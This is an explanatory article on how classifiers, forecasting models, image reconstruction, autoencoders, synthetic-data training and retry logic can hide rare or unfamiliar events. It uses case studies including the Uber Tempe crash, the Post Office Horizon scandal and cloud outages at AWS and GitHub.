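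In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) therefore call softmax confidence a relative score. It shows which known class fits best, but not whether that class fits well enough. Standard training doesn't correct this, because it rewards a high softmax probability for the right label, which depends on the same differences between class scores. It doesn't teach the network to give low scores to a leak it has never seen.

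Adding a "leak" label would help with leaks, but a designer can add labels only for faults with enough examples. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes a medical example, a classifier trained on four types of epileptic seizure, each with recordings from at least 12 people. Four rarer types, including absence and myoclonic seizures, had too few patients for stable training, so the researchers use them to test whether the system can recognise that a seizure is unfamiliar. A closed-set classifier trained on the same recordings would label every one of those rare seizures as one of the four common types.

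### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown, so it was not strictly a closed-set classifier. But it relied on the label to predict where an object would go, and it could not usefully predict the path of an object labelled "other". The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

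| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
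| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its category. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was, although she was walking across the road. If a label lasted long enough, the software predicted movement again, but in the wrong direction, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane.

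Labelling her a pedestrian might have helped, but the software never did. Although it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept the same label for long enough. The repeated switching was a sign that none of the labels it chose fitted well, but the software discarded the evidence of her movement at each switch.

Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car still could not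 avoid a collision within the braking limit. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck her at 39 mph. It had already slowed from about 45 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had braked immediately within both limits, it would still have hit at 30 to 35 mph. A correct prediction even two seconds earlier would have left far more room to stop.

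The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the event that the system failed to predict was foreseeable.

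Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

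Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which it had disabled partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

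### The Post Office Horizon case

Organisations can also work from a list of explanations that omits the right one. The British Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. When a branch's accounts showed a shortfall, people at the Post Office, not Horizon, decided what it meant.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) describes errors in the Horizon software and the Post Office's response. Bugs sometimes produced losses and gains that existed only in the accounts. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that this could happen. A new version introduced in 2010 had bugs with the same effect.

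The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data were always accurate. Between 2000 and autumn 2013, it prosecuted branch staff in England and Wales, arguing that the losses were real and that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain them. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on Horizon data. In other cases, the Post Office held postmasters liable for the shortfalls under their contracts.

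Ruling out software error has the same effect on probabilities as leaving a label out of softmax. Suppose the evidence about a shortfall makes software error 90% likely, an honest mistake 6% and theft 4%. If an investigator excludes software error, the other two probabilities must add up to 100%, so theft rises to 40% without any new evidence against the postmaster. If the investigator also excludes honest mistakes, theft rises to 100%.

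Postmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and kept complaining for as long as its two versions were in use. The false surpluses were another possible clue, since theft would not explain them. But the Post Office kept denying that Horizon sometimes produced false data. In 2019, after about 555 claimants had taken the Post Office to court, a High Court judge accepted their main arguments in two judgments.

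The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and thousands wrongly held responsible for losses. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* cites the report's figure of about 1,000 people prosecuted and convicted. By mid-2025 the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants.

An "unexplained" category on a form alone would probably not have prevented this. In Tempe the program lacked a suitable prediction, but at Fujitsu and the Post Office some people already had the correct explanation. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could produce such errors.

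He left the detailed evidence for that finding to later volumes. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website, these will appear together, after anyone criticised in them has had a chance to respond. Police are also investigating. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that detectives aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say they need almost twice as many staff to do so.

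### Allowing a classifier to abstain

A classifier that can abstain assigns no known label when the evidence is too weak, and passes the input to a person or a backup system. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) lists two early methods for neural networks, OpenMax and DOC. OpenMax compares the network's internal response to an input with its typical response to each known class, and estimates the chance that the input belongs to none of them. DOC replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each label, so all of them can be low at once. With the raw scores from case B in the tank, DOC would give "lid open" a probability of 0.03%, compared with 73% from softmax.

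Other methods keep the trained classifier and add a score for how unfamiliar the input is. One of the simplest is the energy score. In the form given by *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025), where a higher value means a more familiar input, it is

S = log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The sum inside the brackets is the bottom of the softmax fraction, which contains the information that the division removes. In the tank, S is 2.3 in case A and −7.7 in case B, so the full difference of 10 survives. The decision rule is then:

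- If S is at least τ, give the label with the highest raw score.
- If S is below τ, answer "unknown".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) explains that designers usually set the threshold τ using familiar examples kept out of training. They might choose the value that rejects 5% of those examples. These rejections are false alarms because the inputs are familiar. If the classifier accepts an unfamiliar input, that is a missed event.

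Suppose a classifier's scores average 6 for familiar inputs, 4 for faults that resemble a known one, and −2 for completely different faults. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 2.7 rejects 5% of familiar inputs and accepts only 1% of the completely different faults, but it accepts 74% of the similar ones. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces the share of similar faults accepted to 31%, but the classifier then rejects 31% of familiar inputs.

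The designer can measure the false-alarm rate before the system goes into use. The rate of missed events depends on how closely future faults resemble known ones, and the known examples contain no information about that.

Training can widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests such methods on images of plant diseases. It describes a version that penalises the network when a familiar image gets a poor energy score or an unfamiliar one gets a good score. The training requires examples of unfamiliar images, but a new disease may resemble none of them.

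*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that when a program locates objects before classifying them, any object the detector misses also gets no unfamiliarity score. Even a correct "unknown" label is useful only if the rest of the system responds sensibly to it. Uber's software classified the woman in Tempe as "other" several times, and each time predicted that she would stand still.

### Inputs close to a known class

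The similar faults in the tank correspond to what researchers call near-out-of-distribution inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes them as the hardest case and the most relevant to safety. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that methods that measure an input's distance from the training data also struggle with these inputs, because they lie near known classes.

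Chen and colleagues measured the problem on three image collections. They trained classifiers on 100 bird species, 50 aircraft variants and 500 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then tested them on similar species, variants and objects that were not in the training classes. They paid special attention to confident unknowns, which are unfamiliar images that a classifier labels with a softmax confidence of at least 90%. These errors are particularly dangerous where a system sends only low-confidence cases to a person, because nobody reviews the confident ones.

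The table compares the energy score at its usual threshold, the same score at a stricter threshold, and the researchers' own method, EGUR-A.

| Images | Method | Known images rejected | Unknown images accepted | Confident unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Energy, usual | 14.5% | 31.8% | 62.2% |
| Birds | Energy, stricter | 41.1% | 14.7% | 33.3% |
| Birds | EGUR-A | 41.1% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
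| Aircraft | Energy, usual | 22.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| Aircraft | Energy, stricter | 69.8% | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| Aircraft | EGUR-A | 69.8% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | Energy, usual | 16.4% | 19.1% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet | Energy, stricter | 23.8% | 13.9% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | EGUR-A | 23.8% | 12.7% | 33.6% |

At the usual threshold, the energy score let through more than half of the confident unknowns in every collection, and nearly all of those in the aircraft collection. Stricter thresholds caught more unknowns but also rejected more objects from known categories. A system that rejects 70% of the aircraft it was trained to recognise would have little practical use.

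EGUR-A checks the class that the classifier proposes for an image. It tests whether the image lies close enough to that class's training examples, whether another class fits equally well, and whether the most similar training images mostly belong to the proposed class. It also compares the image's distances from the centres of the competing classes. It uses the weakest result, so a good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. EGUR-A then combines this result with a measure of how far the image departs from the training data as a whole.

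This reduced confident mistakes, but simpler methods sometimes did better. At the same rejection rate, a plain threshold on softmax confidence accepted 9.7% of all unknown birds, compared with 11.6% for EGUR-A. On ImageNet, a combination of softmax confidence and departure from the training data accepted 32.3% of the confident unknowns, slightly fewer than EGUR-A. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot separate an unknown from a known class if the network represents them identically.

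A more capable network did not solve the problem either. With a softmax threshold, replacing an older image network with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft that the classifier accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But the share of confident unknowns that it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. Clearly different images were much easier to reject. Neither the bird version nor the aircraft version of EGUR-A accepted any of the texture photographs used to test it.

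A test's design can also distort its results. If researchers choose a class that the network has already learned and merely relabel it as unknown, the data that define "familiar" still include that class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* warns that the resulting score may reflect this contamination instead of the detector's quality.

Good results on varied everyday photographs may not carry over to specialised equipment. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that established methods perform worse in medical imaging, remote sensing and industrial inspection, where the training images come from one narrow field. There, a new fault may differ from a familiar one only in a small detail.

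## Prediction models that average out rare events

A classifier can mislabel a new fault as a familiar one, and a model that predicts a single number can average the fault out, because the number with the smallest expected error is usually close to what happens on ordinary days.

### Why the best single forecast gives no warning

Suppose that tomorrow brings a 1% chance of 100 mm of rain, enough to flood a town, and otherwise no rain at all. A model has to predict one number, f, and its training penalises the squared difference between f and the rain that falls. The expected penalty is

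0.01(100 − f)² + 0.99f² = f² − 2f + 100

Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on 1% of days, none falls on the rest, and a model has no information about which days will be wet. If the model forecasts f mm every day and the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and rainfall, the expected penalty is f² − 2f + 100, which is smallest at f = 1. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, its expected value for forecasts between 0 and 100 mm is 1 + 0.98f, which is smallest at f = 0.

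| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100 | 1 |
| 1 mm | 99 | 1.98 |
| 100 mm | 9,900 | 99 |

Nobody would expect a flood from a forecast of 0 mm or 1 mm of rain. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that, in general, squared error favours the mean of the possible outcomes and absolute error favours the median. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that squared error is the most popular measure among academic researchers.

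A model that outputs probabilities can output the 1% chance of a flood. One way to train it is to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. The expected score, 0.01(1 − p)² + 0.99p², is lowest at p = 0.01, the true probability. A town that can spend €5,000 to protect itself against €1 million of damage should do so, because the expected damage is €10,000. A forecast of 1 mm would not justify the spending, because a day of certain drizzle would produce the same forecast.

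Weather centres usually express probabilities through an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. A small ensemble can miss a rare event. If each of 50 independent forecasts has a 1% chance of showing a flood, about 60% of such ensembles will contain no flood.

Uncertainty about where an event will happen has the same effect as uncertainty about whether it will happen. Suppose a storm will certainly drop 20 mm of rain on one of ten towns, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town has a squared error of 400 there and another 400 in the town where the rain falls. The expected total squared error is 720 for picking one town, 400 for forecasting no rain, and 360 for predicting 2 mm everywhere. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes how this double penalty for misplaced rain pushes learned weather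 models towards unrealistically smooth forecasts.

Misplacing a small weather feature adds more squared error than misplacing a large one by the same distance. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that a 50 km error in position produces about 1,600 times as much squared error for a thunderstorm system as for a wave that spans much of the planet.

### Learned weather models and broken records

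In the past few years, neural networks trained on decades of weather data have overtaken physics-based models on many standard tests. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested whether that advantage holds when the weather breaks local records. *Science Advances* published the final version in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

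The team took the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month and each cell of a global grid. In 2020, the reconstructed weather over land broke these limits 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells. The team then compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from ECMWF. Each of the four issues a single forecast.

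Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models predicted wind better at nearly all lengths. When the weather broke a record, HRES had smaller errors at almost every length, with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that Erich Fischer, a climate scientist on the team, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

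Several replies in 2026 argue that averaging could produce the same pattern. Suppose the best possible forecast for a day has a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41 °C, so the mean forecast is 3 °C too low. On days above 42 °C, it is 4.7 °C too low. The shortfall grows with the margin above the record, even though no better single forecast was possible. Choosing the test cases by their outcome creates this effect, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

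Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, add that HRES follows one possible future, whereas a model trained on squared error averages over many, so the comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. This doesn't fully explain HRES's lead. In the example, a physics-based run that picked one possible future at random would also average 38 °C on the record days, and its squared errors would be larger than those of the mean forecast. To do better than the mean forecast, HRES must have had extra information, predicted extremes too readily, or benefited from how the researchers measured errors.

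Zhang's team anticipated part of this and also compared cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES still performed better. But in their main comparison, they judged HRES against ECMWF's own operational estimate of the weather, and the learned models against ERA5, a separate reconstruction that those models had been trained on.

The choice of reference data matters a great deal for temperature. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when all models were scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were scored against the operational estimate. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that the learned models have a real weakness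 is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

A single averaged forecast may also contain useful information about extremes even when it underestimates them. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted each model's forecasts into probabilities based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts. If record temperatures often follow a model's forecast of 38 °C, the conversion assigns that forecast a high probability of a record. After conversion, forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. The conversion used the same data as the test, so the results show the forecasts' potential rather than what a weather service would have achieved.

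Newer learned models avoid much of the averaging by producing ensembles of forecasts. Wessel's team compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble still gave less accurate probabilities for records than the learned models did.

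On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any physics-based ensemble member had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

These results also depend on the dataset used to check the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational estimate contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two learned ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when checked against the operational estimate, but their lead was inconsistent against ERA5. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although both missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

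Van Velthoven's team tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Their main score measures only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, and includes days on which no record fell. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one. For thresholds two standard deviations beyond the old record, they scored 55% to 62% better.

Much of that gain came from fewer false alarms. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. When a record was broken, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and at the more extreme threshold they were 18% worse. Only 28 cases passed that threshold, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, which helps in the few cases when it does. The wind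 results were mixed, and the smallest model, GenCast-mini, did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, which also produce ensemble forecasts, both underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

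Whether learned models can extrapolate remains an open question, because record-breaking weather in one place may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere. A stricter test removes all such weather from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a test of this kind, in which a model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms.

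### Lesions that image reconstruction can remove

Medical scanners also rely on prediction. An MRI scanner builds an image from many separate measurements, and taking only a fraction of them shortens the scan. But infinitely many images fit this incomplete data, so a learned model fills the gaps with what was likely in the scans it was trained on.

Suppose a small patch of tissue is either healthy or contains a bright lesion, and 1 in 100 such patches in the training data has one. If the measurements can't distinguish the two, a model trained on squared error draws the lesion at 1% of its real brightness. If the measurements are ten times as likely with a lesion as without one, the probability of a lesion rises to only 9%, and the model draws it at 9% of its real brightness. A model that picks the most likely image leaves the lesion out until the measurements are more than 99 times as likely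 with a lesion as without one.

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun and colleagues found that neural networks trained to reconstruct images could miss a small structural change, such as a tumour. The networks could also turn a nearly invisible disturbance into a severe artefact, and they sometimes produced worse images when given more measurements. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a response to that work, older methods that assume only a simple mathematical structure in the image could capture the small details that the networks missed.

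Newer methods can generate several possible images from one scan, but Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues point out in *Mind the Detail* (2025) that these methods mostly repeat the most likely images. Even if a method sampled perfectly, a lesion with a 9% probability would be missing from all three independent samples about 75% of the time. The team instead searched for images that differed as much as possible in medically relevant regions while still matching the measurements. On knee scans, a detection program found more abnormalities in sets of three such images than in three ordinary reconstructions. Radiologists did not judge the images.

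In *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the individual lesions lost when blurred brain scans are restored. They took sharp scans of 29 people, on which an expert had marked 2,597 lesions, and blurred them to imitate the thick slices common in hospitals. They then used three methods to restore the detail and ran a lesion-detection program on the results. With the best method, the program missed 24% of the lesions it had found in the original scans when the slices were 3 mm thick, and 38% when they were 5 mm thick. Most of the missed lesions were small. Invented lesions were much less common than missed ones.

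Thick slices caused some of that loss by blurring small lesions before the learned model or any other software processed them. The detection program found more lesions after every restoration method than it did in the thick slices alone. One method used a second type of scan as a guide and did no better than simple interpolation, probably because these lesions are often invisible in that type of scan. The program also found only 44% of the smallest lesions in the sharp originals, so the loss figures cover only the lesions it could detect there.

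Studies with human readers had more favourable results. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, two readers found 83.0% of liver lesions on standard-dose CT scans with learned reconstruction and the same share with an older method. Detection with learned reconstruction fell to 65.2% and 58.9% at two lower radiation doses, but the older method did no better at those doses, so the missing measurements mattered more than the choice of software. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* found that three readers had better overall detection scores with a new learned method than with an earlier one, although the share of tumours they found did not change significantly.

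The usual quality scores would not reveal a lost lesion. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated that erasing 100 mm³ of dead brain tissue from an image would change a standard score, averaged over the whole image, by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% increase in average squared error. They reviewed 263 studies and could identify only 18 that reported both such a score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. Their review does not estimate how often erasure happens in practice.

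### Anomalies that a model copies too well

Anomaly detectors that use reconstruction error work only if the model reconstructs unusual inputs poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input, that was trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and then given 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe had the highest reconstruction error, 0.062, because the network had learned to rebuild only digits.

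If the network had learned to copy any input exactly, the shoe's error would have been zero. Designers try to prevent this by forcing the data through a narrow compressed form, but that does not always work. In the heated tank, each percentage point of heater output adds 1 °C, so normal pairs of output and water temperature lie on a straight line. Suppose a model trains on outputs between 35% and 45% and stores each pair as one number, its position along that line. If someone mistakenly sets the thermostat to 90 °C, the heater settles at 70%. This pair is far outside the training data but still on the line, so the model can rebuild it with zero error. A leak that cools the water to 57 °C at 40% output moves the pair off the line and does produce an error.

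*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can reproduce anomalies that lie beyond the range of its normal data, as in the tank, or between two normal groups. Some anomalies, including obvious ones, go completely undetected. The danger is greatest when training lowers the error on normal data without limiting what else the network can reproduce.

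An MRI model erases a lesion because its measurements are incomplete and it fills the gaps with healthy tissue. An autoencoder receives the whole anomaly and may reproduce it in its output. Making the model more flexible can therefore help the MRI model but harm the autoencoder. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) lists several attempts to fix this, such as training with artificial anomalies or deliberately damaged normal samples, but notes that researchers still do not fully understand when autoencoders can be reliable. In the tank, a separate limit on the water temperature would catch the wrong thermostat setting regardless of the reconstruction error.

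### Training on a model's own output

A model that generates text, images or simulated data can lose rare cases even if it learns every frequency correctly. Suppose a set of 100 daily weather records contains one flood. A model trained on them gives floods a probability of 1% and generates 100 new days. The chance that none of them has a flood is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a second model learns only from those flood-free days, it gives floods a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained only on the output of the one before it.

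If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, floods disappear by the fifth generated set in about 73% of cases and by the tenth in about 84%. In the long run they disappear in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% every generated day has a flood. Sunny days can also disappear by chance, but this is much less likely because they start with a much larger share.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for this kind of degradation in 2023, and *Nature* published their paper in 2024. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes their warning as one about repeated training on synthetic data alone. Other researchers soon replied that developers would normally keep the original data and add to it.

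The difference is large, as the weather example shows. Let v be the variance of the error in the flood frequency that comes from having only 100 original days. If each new set replaces the last, every round adds about another v, and by the tenth set the total is about 10v. If each new set joins the earlier ones, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the pool and adds v/100. The total is then

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

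which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) studied the same contrast in linear regression and found that accumulating data avoids the collapse.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues instead that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But one of its main comparisons holds the total amount of training data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. It also counts any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic, whereas the weather example assumes that the first model learns the frequencies exactly.

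The two sides also mean different things by collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) focuses mainly on whether the error grows without limit, which accumulation prevents. *Strong Model Collapse* focuses on whether the model does worse than one trained only on real data, so the findings of both papers can hold for the same model. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause harm and that accumulating real data reduces the harm.

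Fresh data and careful selection can help further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an experiment with a pool of 32,768 original images, 10,000 generated ones and 10,000 new real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images chosen from the pool by a selection method did better than both a model trained on a random 40,000 and the first model, which was trained only on the original images.

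Much of the theoretical dispute concerns average error on real data, which rare events hardly affect. Retaining the original records keeps at least one flood in the pool, but floods can still become rarer. If the first 100 generated days contain none, which happens 37% of the time, floods go from one day in 100 to one in 200.

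## Software that recovers from errors without reporting them

Software can hide an error in less than a second by repeating the failed operation until it works. Programmers add automatic recovery because most errors are brief and users rarely want to hear about them.

### How retries hide failures

Large online services run on thousands of computers that send each other requests. Some requests fail because a computer is busy or the network drops a message, so the sending program usually tries again. Suppose it makes up to three attempts, and each fails with probability p, independently of the others. The user sees an error only if all three fail, which happens with probability p³. The program makes a second attempt only if the first fails, and a third only if the first two fail, so the average number of attempts is 1 + p + p².

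| Attempts that fail | Requests that fail for the user | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 2.71 |
| 100% | 100% | 3 |

An operator who watches only what users see would hardly notice the share of failed attempts rising from 1% to 10%. An alarm set to sound when 1% of requests fail for the user won't sound until 21.5% of attempts are failing. Before that, the evidence is in the extra attempts, which are the software's equivalent of heater power or a turned control wheel.

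The formula applies only when failures are independent. If one server in ten is broken and every retry goes back to the same server, 10% of requests still fail for the user, and the average request takes 1.2 attempts. Retries also multiply when programs call each other in a chain. If three programs in a row each make up to three attempts and the database at the end is down, one click can send it 27 requests.

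### Outages that outlast their cause

Retries do the most harm when a service is already overloaded. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If more than 1,000 arrive, a queue builds up, and the service wastes much of its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. It might then answer only 500 a second in time.

After a surge in demand overloads the service for a minute, demand returns to its usual 700 requests a second. Without retries, the service recovers, because 700 is well within its capacity. With up to three attempts per request, the failure rate settles at 66% of attempts, and the average request takes 2.1 attempts. This produces about 1,465 attempts a second, which keeps the service overloaded, and 29% of users' requests fail. The service recovers only if demand falls below 571 requests a second. At 571, half of the attempts fail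 and the average request takes 1.75 attempts, for a total of 1,000 attempts a second.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of outage a metastable failure. Drawing on years of operating very large systems, the paper observes that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. It describes protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched public incident reports and studied 22 such failures in depth, at organisations ranging from the largest cloud companies to small firms. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) used queueing theory and simulation to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable.

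One protection is a retry budget, which caps retries at a fixed share of requests. With a budget of 10%, the service in the example would receive at most 770 attempts a second, and the overload would end by itself.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, began applying retry limits and budgets throughout its systems after an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) attributes the outage to a peak in traffic that one data centre could not handle. Slow replies then triggered a hidden retry bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor. On its status page, GitHub estimates that the bug multiplied traffic about tenfold, which delayed the recovery of a service that its AI coding assistant depends on. Engineers had to stop the retries before they could safely restore traffic.

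### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database became unreachable in Northern Virginia, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how several automatic recovery mechanisms contributed.

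The fault began in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. For resilience, AWS runs three independent copies of a program that applies new plans to the directory. One copy had to retry several updates and fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but by the time it updated DynamoDB's main entry, that was no longer true, and it overwrote a newer plan with its old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the entry empty and the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair. Engineers restored the directory manually by 2:25 a.m.

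EC2, the AWS service that provides virtual computers, did not recover when the DynamoDB database did. A management program holds a lease on each physical server. To keep the lease, it must check in with the server every few minutes, which depends on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage, and EC2 can't start new virtual computers on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the program queued more attempts to replace them.

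AWS calls this congestive collapse. It fits the description of a metastable failure because it continued after the original fault was gone. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the database had recovered, they limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines to empty their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

A different recovery mechanism then started removing healthy machines from service. AWS tests the machines behind its load balancers, which distribute traffic, and removes any that fail. That morning, the tests included new virtual computers whose network settings had not yet arrived. Even healthy machines alternately failed and passed, so the system repeatedly removed and restored them.

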